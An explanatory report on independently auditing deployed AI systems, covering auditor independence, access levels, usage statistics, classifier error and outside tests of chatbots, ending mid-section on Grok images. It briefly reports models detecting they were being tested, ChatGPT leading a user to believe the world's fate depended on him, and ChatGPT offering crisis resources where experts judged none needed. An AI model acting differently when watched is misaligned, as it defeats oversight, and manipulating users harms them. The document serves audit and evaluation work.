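# Independent audits of deployed AI systems: what they can show about use and effects, and who should commission them

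## What an independent audit is and what it can measure

An independent audit of a deployed AI system is a structured examination, against stated questions or criteria, by a party that neither built nor operates the system. The system may be a public chatbot, a program that ranks job applicants or a model that warns nurses when a patient is getting worse. Its developer is the organisation that builds it or the model inside it, and its deployer is the organisation that puts it to use, such as a hospital or an employer. Some companies are both.

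The method is older than modern AI. In Penn Engineering's *Opening AI's Black Box* (2026), Danaé Metaxa, a computer scientist at the University of Pennsylvania, traces it to the 1960s, when social scientists began testing whether employers and lenders obeyed the new civil rights laws. One of the earliest software audits examined SABRE, a flight-booking system that American Airlines developed in 1960. Competitors noticed that flights were consistently missing from its search results and compiled data on the pattern. The US Civil Aeronautics Board opened an investigation in 1983 and eventually banned such "display bias". A record of search results could establish the bias, but measuring how many bookings it diverted takes different data.

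### Audits and related activities

Much testing of AI systems is internal evaluation, in which the developer or deployer examines its own product. *Independent Evaluations* (2024), from the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), judged internal evaluation more mature than independent evaluation and noted that insiders have ready access to the relevant material. It also warned that organisations may go easier on themselves than outsiders would and often keep the results private. Certification is narrower than an audit. A certifying body attests that a product or organisation meets a fixed standard and does not examine questions outside that standard.

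The term "assurance" has no settled meaning. *Assessing AI* (Bogen, 2025), a survey for the Center for Democracy and Technology, uses it for outside verification of an organisation's claims. *Auditing AI Behavior* (Diakopoulos, 2026) suggests using it for checks by a company's own product team, which is nearly the opposite.

Auditing overlaps most with routine monitoring. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), report AI 800-4 from the US standards agency NIST, defines monitoring as any type of measurement, possibly continuous, of a system in at least partial working operation, which would include an audit of a live system. Participants in the workshops behind the report asked how monitoring and auditing differ, and the report lists this as an open question. A usable distinction is that monitoring gives whoever runs the system a stream of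 readings, while an audit ends with an outsider's conclusion on a stated question. Monitoring data may be part of the evidence for that conclusion.

Authors also disagree about how much an auditor must be able to see. The 2026 book *Auditing AI*, by the Marquand House Collective, defines an audit as "a rigorous and systematic evaluation of the core claims, expectations, or standards" that pertain to a system. Under this definition, which Diakopoulos quotes, an auditor doesn't need inside access. Metaxa, a member of the collective, says that AI audits are typically done from the outside, without the company's consent, whereas in a financial audit the company must hand over its data.

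In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) argue that AI audits should resemble financial audits. They write about frontier developers, meaning companies whose models are at most a year behind the state of the art. They require an audit to be based on "deep, secure access to non-public information" and call work without such access an assessment. By that standard, SABRE's competitors did not conduct audits. Outsiders can miss faults that only internal records would reveal, but auditors who need a company's permission may give up some control over what they examine and publish. A broad definition of an audit includes both kinds of work, so readers have to check what access each auditor had.

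An outside firm can test an AI system without auditing it. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body of leading AI developers, describes arrangements in which third parties add to a developer's testing capacity but do little to judge its claims. Bogen gives the example of METR, a research organisation that ran model evaluations with AI companies and said in 2024 that nobody should consider those evaluations meaningful oversight.

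### Five roles, and where independence can fail

An audit is independent if the examined party cannot steer it and the auditors have no stake in the result. Rules often consider only the auditor. Under New York City's law on hiring software, for example, independence depends on whether the auditor helped to build or use the tool and has a job with, or a financial interest in, the companies involved. Bogen puts more weight on who decides which systems are reviewed, what the auditor may ask and what becomes public, and on whether the auditor hopes for more work from the same client. Different parties can control these decisions, so it helps to separate five roles.

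The commissioning party decides that an audit will happen, sets its questions and selects the auditor. The payer may be a different party. The auditor examines the developer, the deployer or both. Someone must also decide whether to release the findings, and in what form.

In an invented case, a hospital group buys software that scores patients every hour for their risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and alerts a nurse when the score is high. The group commissions an audit to find out whether the alerts reach nurses in time. It picks a university statistics team that has no other dealings with the group or the software company. Under the purchase contract, the company pays the team a fee set in advance, whatever the findings, and may withhold any finding it regards as confidential.

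Suppose the team finds timely alerts in three of the group's hospitals and late ones in the fourth, and the software company, which controls publication, releases a summary that covers only the first three. The auditors were independent and every sentence in the summary is true, yet a buyer elsewhere who hears that a university team did the work will draw the wrong conclusion. The hospital group, which commissioned the audit, also limited what it could show. It asked the auditors to examine only the steps up to an alert reaching a nurse, so they did not check whether its own understaffed wards then acted on the alerts. Payment is a further risk because many assessors are small organisations that, according to Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI*, can become financially dependent on the companies they evaluate.

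Real audits differ in the same ways. Bogen compares two in which hiring-software companies brought in outside auditors. HireVue, which sells assessments based on video interviews, hired the auditing firm ORCAA. HireVue published the report, but readers had to accept a legal agreement first, and the report did not disclose how much HireVue could influence the wording. Pymetrics funded academic researchers through a grant to their university and paid before they delivered results. Its contract barred the company from editing or restricting the findings, apart from proprietary information, and the researchers published the contract and budget. Other scholars still criticised apparent conflicts of interest.

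Several parties can share the job of commissioning an audit. Under Meta's settlement of a US government case over discriminatory housing advertisements, the company could propose an outside reviewer, and the government could accept the proposal or ask the court to select someone else.

The White House accord of 29 September 2026 calls on large AI developers to bring in outside auditors or evaluators. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, objects that the accord does not define who qualifies or what independence requires, so two developers could meet the same commitment with very different rigour. Her firm sells AI assurance and stands to gain from the accreditation she recommends.

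### Access and timing

An auditor's access limits the questions it can answer. Outside, or black-box, testing relies on the inputs and outputs available to any user. For example, the auditor might ask a chatbot questions and record the replies. Inside access covers a developer's non-public material. It may consist of logs, documents and staff interviews, or extend to model internals such as parameters, which are numbers set during training. Once a system is in use, the deployer often holds records that the developer lacks.

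An auditor who wants to know how many people use a model, or what happened to them afterwards, needs logs and outcome records, because the model's parameters do not contain that information. Access to the parameters is useful for other questions, such as Diakopoulos's example of whether further training would undo a chatbot's guardrails.

Brundage and colleagues grade audits on four "AI Assurance Levels", according to the confidence that each can justify.

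- **Limited assurance** typically takes a few weeks and covers one system. The auditor can try several versions of the model and switch off its filters, which goes beyond ordinary outside testing, but takes most of the company's statements on trust. Such an audit can catch glaring failures. It cannot detect a gap between the company's documents and its actual practice.
- **Moderate assurance** takes months and adds internal records and wider staff interviews. It can expose cherry-picked test results, though not sophisticated fraud.
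- **High assurance** and **very high assurance** require multiyear or continuous oversight. Brundage and colleagues judged neither feasible in January 2026.

They estimate, with very high uncertainty, that limited assurance costs $300,000 to $600,000 and moderate assurance $1 million or more. Their scheme excludes companies that only deploy other firms' models, so it would not cover the hospital wards in the sepsis example, where an audit of effects has to take place.

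A one-time audit describes the system as it was during the test. Brundage and colleagues warn that its conclusions can become misleading within days or weeks, because models, the surrounding software and users' behaviour all change, and they want every finding to come with the conditions under which it no longer holds. Periodic audits repeat the measurement and can show a trend. Continuous audits use automated checks to catch changes as they occur, which is difficult without the company's cooperation. An audit after an incident may well establish the cause, but it can't be used to estimate how often the system fails, because the case was selected for having gone wrong.

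### From users to harms

Utilisation means how much people use a system, who they are, what tasks they bring to it and how they go about them. An effect is the difference that a system makes to an outcome, compared with what would have happened without it. Between the two lies the system's behaviour. A simple product connects them:

**harm per week = users × share who meet a situation × failure rate × share of failures that cause harm**

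Suppose a chatbot has 1,000,000 users in a given week, 0.2% of them (2,000 people) describe symptoms of a medical emergency, and the chatbot wrongly reassures 5% of that group. That makes 100 failures a week, an unknown number of which cause harm. If one failure in a hundred leads to injury, one person is injured each week; if half do, 50 are.

The failure rate here, meaning how often the system behaves badly once the situation has arisen, is 5%. The prevalence of failure, meaning the share of all users who experience it, is 0.01%, or one in 10,000. A critic can accurately quote the larger figure and a developer the smaller one.

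| Factor | In the example | Evidence that can supply it |
|---|---|---|
| Users | 1,000,000 a week | Usage logs; surveys, less exactly |
| Share who meet the situation | 0.2% | Usage logs; data donation |
| Failure rate | 5% | Outside testing; expert grading of logged replies; outcome validation |
| Share of failures that cause harm | Unknown | Follow-up of the people affected; experiments with a comparison group |

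A usage log is the developer's or deployer's record of real interactions. In data donation, users give researchers copies of their own histories. Outcome validation compares a system's past outputs with records of what later happened. It suits systems that make predictions, such as the sepsis software. Incident reports can prove that a harm is possible, but they don't include the number of uses the cases came from.

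Multiplying the factors gives a correct estimate only if they describe the same people. An auditor might get the 5% from 200 carefully written test prompts, ten of which drew a bad answer. Sampling error alone would then give a 95% confidence interval of roughly 2.4% to 9%, or about 50 to 180 failures a week. Real users may also write more vaguely than the auditor did, and testing more prompts similar to the auditor's would not correct for that.

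Averages can also hide large differences. Metaxa and colleagues tested chatbots on US abortion law and found an average accuracy of about 78% across the states, but accuracy was 99% in Vermont and as low as 44% in North Dakota. Using these errors and national pregnancy data, they estimated, conservatively in their view, that over 1.3 million people could be getting incorrect information at any given time. As Metaxa describes it, the calculation starts from the number of pregnant people and doesn't include a measured share who ask chatbots such questions. The figure is therefore an estimate of how many people could be misled if they asked. Researchers would need usage data to count actual failures, and evidence of what people did with the wrong answers to count harms.

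The last factor is also the hardest to estimate because it requires showing that the chatbot caused the harm. Some of the people it wrongly reassured would have stayed at home anyway. The product of the factors also omits people whom the chatbot correctly told to seek help and who might otherwise have stayed at home. Even a complete count of harms therefore covers only part of a system's overall effect.

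### Why measurement after deployment is still immature

For NIST AI 800-4, Rao and colleagues held three workshops in April and May 2025 with people from government, industry, universities and civil society, and reviewed 87 papers. Their report collects practitioners' and researchers' views on the obstacles but does not measure how common each obstacle is. The obstacles are relevant to every factor in the product.

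Participants wanted to know who uses a system without collecting information that identifies individuals. One said the stakes are different if the users are children or doctors. Employers cannot see which staff use AI services through personal accounts. Developers may not know how their customers use a model unless the deployer monitors use and reports it to them, and privacy law can prevent the deployer from sharing its logs. Even with the logs, an analyst cannot always tell what a user was trying to do.

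To calculate a failure rate, an auditor needs correct answers for comparison, but in live use these often arrive late, are expensive to obtain or never arrive. With the sepsis software, for example, if a nurse treats a patient after an alert and the patient stays well, the record may not show whether the alert was right. Generative systems are also harder to measure because they can answer the same prompt differently each time. Some models have detected that they were being tested, so they may behave differently with real users.

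Harm is even harder to observe. Workshop participants complained that incident monitoring depends heavily on news coverage, and each public incident database applies its own criteria. A small harm spread over thousands of people may be undetectable in any single case.

Some obstacles are organisational. Participants described a lack of incentives to report incidents, and one said that an organisation can take months to approve a field study. There are no agreed standards for what to measure or how. Outside evaluations "are often one-off events", in one participant's words. Another question from the workshops was how to build lasting infrastructure for continuous outside evaluation.

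## What usage records show about who uses a system and for what

Usage logs can show how many people use a system and what share of them encounter a given situation, which are two of the factors in the calculation of weekly harm. The company that runs the system holds these logs and rarely lets outsiders read them, though it may publish statistics from them. Those statistics depend on which conversations the company counts and how accurately its software sorts them, so an auditor has to know how the company produced the statistics.

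### How a developer turns conversations into statistics

Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues (2025), in *How People Use ChatGPT*, describe the process for OpenAI's chatbot. Their team, from OpenAI, Duke University and Harvard, worked in four steps:

1. They drew about 1.1 million conversations at random from those that consumers held with ChatGPT between May 2024 and June 2025, then picked one user message from each.
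2. A language model stripped names and other personal details from the text.
3. Another model, GPT-5-mini, assigned each message to categories such as work or non-work. It also received up to ten earlier messages, because a request like "10 more" means nothing alone.
4. The researchers counted the labels and published totals. They reported no figures for groups of fewer than 100 users.

No member of the team read any user's messages. The minimum group size protects individuals, but it also removes small groups from the results. If the occupational data included 99 anaesthesiologists, for example, the analysis would merge them into a broader category such as medical professionals. An auditor studying a small, vulnerable group of users would face the same limit.

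In July 2025 ChatGPT had about 700 million weekly users, who sent 18 billion messages a week. OpenAI counts accounts and browsers, so the user figure somewhat overstates the number of people. Messages unrelated to work rose from 53% of the total in June 2024 to 73% a year later. Practical guidance, seeking information and writing made up about 77% of conversations, and computer programming only 4.2% of messages. Among users who stated their age, those aged 18 to 25 sent about 46% of messages. Relationships and personal reflection made up 1.9% of messages, a share Chatterji and colleagues call "fairly small", though at the volume of June 2025 it would be about 50 million messages a day.

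These percentages cover only part of ChatGPT's use. The researchers excluded users who said they were under 18, had opted out of letting OpenAI train on their messages, or had not logged in, along with deleted conversations and banned or deactivated accounts. They also excluded business, enterprise and education plans, so the 73% is weak evidence about employees who use ChatGPT through an employer's licence. People may be more likely to delete conversations on sensitive subjects, which would make the 1.9% too low, but the paper doesn't report what the excluded conversations were about. OpenAI didn't release its first report on teenagers' use until 2026, according to *ChatGPT's teen suicide safeguards failed to alert parents* (Chakarian, 2026).

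Picking one message per conversation also gives long and short conversations equal weight. Suppose someone sends 500 messages about loneliness in one conversation and a single recipe request in each of ten others. Loneliness is the subject of 1 of the 11 conversations but 500 of the 510 messages. The weights the paper describes match each day's message total and would not correct for this. Conversations with companion chatbots can run that long. In *When Chatbots Accommodate* (2026), a study of how such chatbots respond to vulnerable people, transcripts from the companion app Replika averaged 564 turns, mainly because of a few very long ones.

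### Anthropic's Economic Index

Anthropic publishes similar statistics about its assistant, Claude, in a series called the Economic Index. It generates many of the measures in the January 2026 edition by asking Claude set questions about anonymised transcripts (Anthropic, 2026). The measure of Claude's success is one of these, so it relies on Claude's assessment of its own work.

Anthropic (2026) sampled conversations every day for the June 2026 edition of its report, whereas earlier editions each used a seven-day sample. Use varied with the date. Personal use rose from around 35% of conversations on weekdays to just under 50% at weekends, and requests about tax were eight times as common on 14 April, just before the US filing deadline, as on an average day in May. Anthropic also classified conversations by what people got from them. Explanations accounted for 17%, documents and reports for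 15%, and guidance for 11%.

Usage shares from different developers are comparable only if they have the same denominator. Chatterji and colleagues contrast their figure of 4.2% for programming with an earlier Anthropic figure of 33%, but the first is a share of all ChatGPT messages and the second is a share of work-related conversations. Technical help, which includes mathematics and data analysis as well as programming, made up just over 10% of work-related ChatGPT messages. The gap is still large, and Chatterji and colleagues attribute it partly to the two products having different kinds of users.

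Usage is also becoming harder to count consistently as AI systems do more work on their own. For blog posts and articles, the median conversation in Claude's chat products involved 13 exchanges, whereas the median session in Claude Code, its programming agent, contained one human prompt. Counting prompts would make Claude Code users look like much lighter users than chat users.

Anthropic also linked usage data to survey answers from about 9,700 people. Managers were 23% of the respondents, but management tasks made up only 4% of sessions, which suggests that managers mostly use Claude for other things. An analyst who inferred users' occupations from their tasks would miss most of the managers. The survey also has gaps, because Anthropic dropped people with fewer than five sessions and only 12% of the linked respondents were women.

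A single developer's logs also leave out its users' activity on other developers' systems. *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated* (2026), a study of established ChatGPT users who take part in paid online research, found that 312 of 408 participants (76.5%) used another chatbot more than once a month.

### Records that outsiders can obtain

CDT's *Grounding AI Policy* (2024) recommended that AI companies build tools for data donation. Researchers have since collected donated chat histories through ChatGPT's export function and the European right to a copy of one's personal data. For *How People Use ChatGPT* (which shares its main title with the OpenAI study), Roy Chowdhury and Garimella paid 1,252 people in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan for their complete histories, 202,590 conversations in total. Commercial data firms also broker donations. *When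 AI Becomes Hard to Understand* (2026) used ChatGPT and Gemini histories obtained through one such firm, Measure Protocol, which paid the donors.

Donated histories exclude people who refuse to share them, and donors can hold back or delete conversations. *From Reliance to Overreliance* (2026) draws on a survey of 303 users of Replika and Character.AI, another companion service. Of these, 167 agreed to donate conversations, but 37 supplied only screenshots, which left 130 people. Researchers then exclude some of what they receive. *When Chatbots Accommodate* began with 553 donated transcripts, and its researchers kept 145 after removing very short ones and role-play unconnected to the user's real identity.

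It is hard to test whether people who donate their records differ from other users, because researchers usually know little about those who refuse. *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research* offers a partial test. The researchers already had measures of ChatGPT use for 767 people when they asked them to share their histories on the research platform Prolific as well. The 425 who did so had a median of 0.252 ChatGPT conversations a day, negligibly different from the median of 0.259 for the other 342. This is mildly reassuring about asking existing participants for more data, but it doesn't cover people who would never have joined the group, and a record of past survey work is less intimate than a chat history.

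One donated chat history can reveal a lot about a single case. With Allan Brooks's permission, Adler (2025) analysed over a million words from an episode in which ChatGPT convinced Brooks that the fate of the world depended on him. *Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis* reports that OpenAI's own safety tooling repeatedly flags ChatGPT's messages to Brooks. This raises a serious question about what OpenAI did with such signals, but one history can't show how many users had similar experiences.

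Researchers can also download public conversation sets. Two of the best known are WildChat, from a free chatbot that ran on OpenAI's models, and LMSYS-Chat-1M, from a site where visitors could choose among models. Neither includes people who use only the ordinary apps. According to *RAW* (2026), a study of how often deployed models refuse requests and how users react, LMSYS-Chat-1M has no dates or user identifiers, so an analyst can't tell how many people the conversations came from. WildChat has dates and a disguised internet address for each user. In one group of WildChat conversations, 76% came from repeat users, and allowing for this made the standard error 6.55 times as large, which is equivalent to cutting the sample to about a fortieth of its size.

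Browsing panels consist of people who let a market-research firm record the websites they visit. These records can show how often members open a chatbot and which services they combine, but usually not what they write. They exclude people who refuse tracking and any use on phones or work computers that the firm's software doesn't cover.

Surveys can reach people who never use AI and so don't appear in usage logs. Chatterji and colleagues cite a survey estimating that 28% of US adults used ChatGPT in late 2024. But surveys miss people who decline to answer, and respondents may misremember or understate their use.

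Courts can force a developer to disclose logs. In the copyright litigation that The New York Times and other publishers brought against OpenAI, a US court ordered the company to hand over a large sample of de-identified ChatGPT conversations. The sample was produced for the dispute, so it leaves out customers and dates outside the order's scope. Confidentiality orders normally restrict such material to the lawyers and their experts, so other researchers can't use it.

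Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act offers a more regular route. Vetted researchers can apply through a national regulator for non-public data to study systemic risks in the EU. Only services that the European Commission has designated as very large online platforms or search engines must provide this data. It therefore leaves out users of other services and may leave out people outside the EU.

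### Do outside records agree with developers' figures?

Roy Chowdhury and Garimella classified the donated conversations with OpenAI's 24 categories and compared the results with OpenAI's published averages. The share of information-seeking was 4.0 percentage points higher in the donated histories and the share of writing 2.5 points higher, while the share of technical help was 5.5 points lower. Work accounted for 20.8% of donated conversations, compared with 27% of messages in OpenAI's figures for June 2025.

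The results are broadly similar, but the comparison can't confirm or refute OpenAI's numbers. The donors came from four countries through a crowdwork site, and their histories ran from December 2022 to February 2026. In OpenAI's series, technical help fell from 12% to around 5% in one year, information-seeking rose from 14% to 24% and writing fell from 36% to 24%. Each change is larger than the corresponding gap between the two studies, so a difference in dates alone could produce the gaps. A proper check would compare the same countries and months, which requires OpenAI to release figures by country and month.

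With the donated histories, the researchers could also look for topics without a fixed list. Health and wellness was the largest theme in both India (8.0% of conversations) and Brazil (9.2%). They also found that WildChat overstated programming by a factor of four to seven relative to the donated sample. This difference matters for OpenAI's study too, because Chatterji and colleagues tested their classifiers on WildChat.

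### Why an auditor must check the classifier

In October 2025 OpenAI published estimates of how many ChatGPT users show signs of mental distress. It estimated that in a given week, 0.15% of users have conversations containing explicit indicators of possible suicidal planning or intent. When a condition is this rare, even a classifier that is almost always right can badly miscount how many people have it.

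Two error rates determine the correction. Sensitivity is the share of true cases that the classifier flags, and specificity is the share of other users whom it correctly leaves unflagged. The flagged group contains the true cases that the classifier caught and the other users whom it flagged by mistake:

**flagged share = true share × sensitivity + (1 − true share) × (1 − specificity)**

Solving for the true share gives:

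**true share = (flagged share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)**

The table applies this to one million users, of whom the classifier flags 1,500, and assumes a sensitivity of 80%. These error rates are illustrations, not OpenAI's measurements.

| Specificity | True share | True cases | Correct flags | False flags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.19% | 1,875 | 1,500 | 0 |
| 99.95% | 0.125% | 1,251 | 1,001 | 499 |
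| 99.9% | 0.06% | 626 | 501 | 999 |

If specificity falls from 99.95% to 99.9%, the estimate halves. These two rows differ by about 625,000 people per billion users, and ChatGPT had more than one billion weekly users by September 2026, according to OpenAI's *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (2026). At a specificity of 99.85%, false flags alone would account for the entire 0.15%, and the estimate would be zero.

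Specificity must also refer to the same unit as the published figure. The totals for July 2025 imply about 26 messages per user per week. Suppose a classifier checked each message separately with a specificity of 99.99%, so that it wrongly flagged one in 10,000 harmless messages. If its errors were independent, it would wrongly flag about 0.26% of users every week, and these errors alone would exceed the published share.

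The error carries over into estimates of harm. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), published with the distress estimates, reports that an update cut unsatisfactory responses to people in distress by 65% to 80%. Halving the estimate of how many people are in distress also halves the estimate of how many still receive such responses.

A small validation sample can't show whether specificity is 99.95% or 99.9%. Even if reviewers read 149 harmless conversations and found no false flags, it could be either figure or well below both. They would need about 6,000 harmless cases with no false flags to be 95% confident that specificity is at least 99.95%. Reading the flagged cases takes less work. In the table, two thirds of the flags are correct at 99.95% specificity and one third at 99.9%, so a random sample of 200 flagged users would easily distinguish the two. Missed cases are harder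 to find, because at 99.95% specificity only about one unflagged user in 4,000 is a true case. Reviewers could concentrate on users whose scores fell just below the threshold, then weight the results to represent all users.

*How People Use ChatGPT*, by Chatterji and colleagues, validated its topic classifier on 149 WildChat conversations, according to a commentary of the same title on the website Thoughtful Technologist. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, agreement among the human labellers was 0.46 for topic and only 0.13 for whether the user seemed satisfied. When people agree so little, their labels are not a firm standard for measuring the model's errors. Small errors do less damage in this study than in a search for rare distress, because its categories are mostly common ones, but the satisfaction figures deserve little weight.

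### What an audit of usage statistics would involve

An auditor would draw a fresh random sample from the complete log rather than use the company's sample, then run the company's filters one at a time and count the conversations each removes. Suppose the exclusions cover 20% of conversations and a topic makes up 1.9% of the rest. If the topic is twice as common among the excluded conversations, its overall share is 2.3%. If nobody knows how common it is there, its overall share could be anywhere from 1.5% to 21.5%. Even a modest sample of the excluded conversations would narrow that range greatly, although privacy commitments may bar an auditor from using some of them.

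At least two people would re-label the same conversations by hand, without seeing the model's labels. They would need the exact instructions that the model received. Chatterji and colleagues published most of theirs but withheld the prompt for judging satisfaction. The labellers would also have to read private conversations, which the OpenAI study avoided. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes OpenAI staff who do this for safety purposes, so human review is possible inside the company. An outside team could work on de-identified text in a secure room and take away only its counts.

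The last task is to recompute the published figures and resolve discrepancies. OpenAI's announcement of the ChatGPT study refers to 1.5 million conversations, but the paper's main sample has 1.1 million. The paper also describes a separate sample of 1.58 million messages from about 130,000 users, which may explain the difference. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella say the study covered roughly 700 million weekly conversations, but 700 million is the number of weekly users.

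No outside party appears to have published a full audit of this kind for a major chatbot. *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (Anthropic, 2026) describes the closest attempt, a pilot in which groups at Stanford, Oxford and METR designed their own studies of Claude usage data and analysed the results independently. This let them pursue their own questions, whereas Anthropic acknowledges that developers' reports often address the company's. But Anthropic chose the groups, ran the data collection and gave them aggregated results without the underlying conversations. Any fault in the sampling or classification would have affected all three studies. The pilot included an outside audit, which Imperial College London carried out according to a report on Webull, but it examined privacy, not the accuracy of the statistics.

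Outsiders can do part of an audit without permission. Chatterji and colleagues released 100,000 WildChat messages with their classifiers' labels, and anyone can re-label a sample to test the classifiers. The test would cover only WildChat's users, who differ from ChatGPT's, and would not check the study's sampling or exclusions.

### What users did next

Usage logs don't record what happens after a conversation ends. Chatterji and colleagues tried to infer from people's next message whether they were satisfied, and by July 2025 their classifier rated more than four times as many interactions good as bad. Even a reliable classifier could miss harm, because someone who has just received dangerous medical advice may thank the chatbot.

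How often people use a system for a task is also a poor guide to how much the task matters. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Study Finds Claude Research Use Centers on Data Analysis* reports that data analysis made up 33.7% of Claude use in 207,049 sessions. The scientists Anthropic surveyed ranked generating ideas and gathering data as more important to research results.

Surveys taken afterward can fill some of the gap. In Anthropic's linked survey, 86% of respondents said Claude had sped up their work, but they were judging their own productivity, and the survey had no comparison group. Controlled trials, such as the one in OpenAI's *Early methods for studying affective use and emotional well-being on ChatGPT* (2025), follow participants over time.

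Investigators need records from outside the company to learn about the gravest outcomes, such as a user's death. NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) describes how Sophie Rottenberg, at 29, confided suicidal thoughts to the chatbot but not to her therapist, her parents or anyone else. Her chat history contained evidence of her distress, but a researcher would have to learn of her death from her family or public records. A usage log shows only that a person stopped writing to the chatbot, whether they recovered, switched to a competitor or died.

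## What tests from outside show about behaviour

An auditor can measure the failure rate used in the calculation of weekly harm by testing a system from outside, without seeing the developer's logs. Four designs are common: scripted prompts with responses graded by experts, test accounts that pose as particular users, pairs of inputs that differ in one trait, and random samples of a system's public outputs. In the first three, the auditor chooses the situations, so the failure rate applies to those situations. A random sample of real outputs also reflects how often the situations arise, so the auditor can use it to estimate how common failures are.

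### Scripted prompts and expert graders

In one kind of outside test, the auditor gives each system a fixed set of prompts under the same conditions, and specialists grade the replies against written criteria. The BBC and the European Broadcasting Union, an alliance of public broadcasters, led a large audit of this kind, published as *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025). Twenty-two broadcasters in 18 countries asked the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity the same 30 questions in May and June 2025. The project team chose the questions from real search queries, such as "Who is the Pope?" and "How did Trump calculate the tariffs?"

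Journalists at the broadcasters graded 2,709 answers without knowing which assistant had written them, and found at least one significant issue in 45% of the answers. For accuracy, "significant" meant that an error could materially mislead the reader. Sourcing was the most common problem (31% of answers), followed by accuracy (20%) and missing context (14%).

The ranking of the assistants depends on the criterion. The last column below covers general factual accuracy and is calculated from the counts in the report's appendix. It excludes misquotation, which the journalists graded separately.

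| Assistant | Any significant issue | Sourcing | Factual accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 76% | 72% | 14% |
| Copilot | 37% | 15% | 18% |
| ChatGPT | 36% | 24% | 20% |
| Perplexity | 30% | 15% | 16% |

Gemini came last overall because of its sourcing. It also misquoted sources most often, but had the lowest rate of significant factual errors. The News International's *AI assistants distort news in nearly half their responses, EBU–BBC study finds* reports that Reuters asked the companies to comment on the findings.

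The 45% failure rate applies to 30 chosen questions, although the EBU and BBC describe their aim as assessing the "scale and prevalence" of issues. Excluding sourcing issues, the share of answers with significant issues ranged from 9% for a question about how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup to 48% for one about whether Trump was starting a trade war. People who mostly ask simple questions would see fewer problems than the average suggests.

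Surveys can show how many people are exposed. Advanced Television's *Trust in news hits record low* (2026) reports that 10% of respondents to the Reuters Institute's international survey now use AI chatbots for news, up three percentage points in a year. The share of people who receive a faulty answer also depends on what they ask and how often, so it can't be calculated by multiplying 10% by 45%. If someone asks five questions and each answer independently has a 20% chance of a significant accuracy problem, they have a 67% chance of receiving at least one such answer.

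### Test accounts that pose as users

Some safeguards depend on who the user appears to be or on what the user has said over several weeks. Auditors test these safeguards by creating accounts with invented identities, sometimes called sock puppets, and using them in character. The Youth AI Safety Institute, part of the US advocacy group Common Sense Media, did this after OpenAI announced protections for teenagers on 18 August 2026. Testers for the institute's *ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) ran more than 4,000 prompts, about half before the launch and half after, mostly on accounts registered to users aged 13 to 17.

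The mental-health test had 390 different prompts. Three psychiatrists decided in advance that 201 of them called for a crisis resource, meaning a hotline, a specific type of professional or a general medical service. ChatGPT offered at least one of these in 77% of cases before the launch and 74% after it. It named a hotline less often (23%, down from 33%) but encouraged the user to talk to a trusted adult more often (94%, up from 87%).

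With 201 prompts in each period, chance alone could easily produce a three-point change. The ten-point fall in hotline referrals is harder to attribute to chance, though related prompts provide less information than the same number of independent ones. Results also differed widely by topic. Hotline referrals fell from 63% to 3% for prompts about depression and from 88% to 77% for those about suicide and self-harm. ChatGPT also offered a crisis resource for 27 of 30 prompts about attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD), though the experts judged that none of them needed one. Some protections worked, such as ChatGPT's refusal of all the romantic and sexual role-play that testers requested.

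OpenAI told Axios that the testing did not accurately reflect how the safeguards work in practice. The company also said its own larger-scale data showed an increase in hotline resources displayed to under-18s during the test period (Fried, 2026, *Not safe for kids*). Both sides could be right, because the institute measured how often a fixed set of prompts led to a hotline referral, and the number of hotlines displayed could rise even if that rate fell. This could happen if more teenagers were using ChatGPT or if it was giving hotlines to people who didn't need them. To resolve the disagreement, OpenAI would have to publish the share of conversations needing a referral in which ChatGPT gave one.

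The two also disagree about alerts to parents. Testers linked more than a dozen new accounts to parent accounts, then discussed suicide, self-harm or disordered eating for up to an hour. No parent account received an alert. Two older accounts that testers had used for weeks produced four alerts in total. The institute concluded that alerts depend more on an account's history than on the severity of a message.

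OpenAI replied that accounts must be linked for about three hours before alerts work. ABC News' *Some guardrails on ChatGPT for Teens don't work as promised* (2026) quotes its objection that "the bulk" of the testing may have ended before then. The institute found that some accounts had been linked for less than three hours and others for longer. It stood by its interpretation but did not say how many were in each group. The older accounts had both a longer history and a longer link, so comparing them with the new ones can't separate the effects of the two. A better test would link new accounts, leave them unused for a day and then start the crisis conversation.

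Timing also affects the test of age prediction, OpenAI's system for identifying teenagers who register as adults. Over seven days, testers sent about 1,000 prompts from accounts registered to 19-year-olds and said they were 13. ChatGPT never moved the accounts to the teen version. But OpenAI told Axios that a prediction can take up to two weeks, so the test shows that a user who says they are 13 can go a week without the full protections, but not whether the system would have worked in the second week.

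### Pairs of inputs that differ in one trait

A paired test checks whether one trait changes a system's output. Suppose an auditor gives a hiring program 1,000 CVs, each in two versions that differ only in whether the name is a man's or a woman's. The program shortlists both versions of 600 CVs, neither version of 320, only the man's version of 50, and only the woman's version of 30.

The shortlisting rates are 65% for men and 63% for women. Only the 80 CVs with different outcomes provide evidence about the direction of any bias. If the name made no difference, a split at least as uneven as 50 to 30 would happen about 3% of the time. The auditor should also submit some pairs of identical CVs, with the same name on both, to measure how often the program gives them different outcomes.

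Because the versions match in every other respect, this design gives good evidence that the name caused the difference. The two-point gap comes from the auditor's CVs and could be larger or smaller among real applicants. The test also does not measure who gets a job, since recruiters may ignore the program's shortlist.

### Random samples of public outputs

Grok, a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, posts images publicly on the social network X when users ask it to. In late December 2025, users began asking it to undress people in photographs or put them in sexual poses. *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, a New York Times investigation (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026), reports that Grok posted more than 4.4 million images in nine days, compared with 311,762 in the previous nine.

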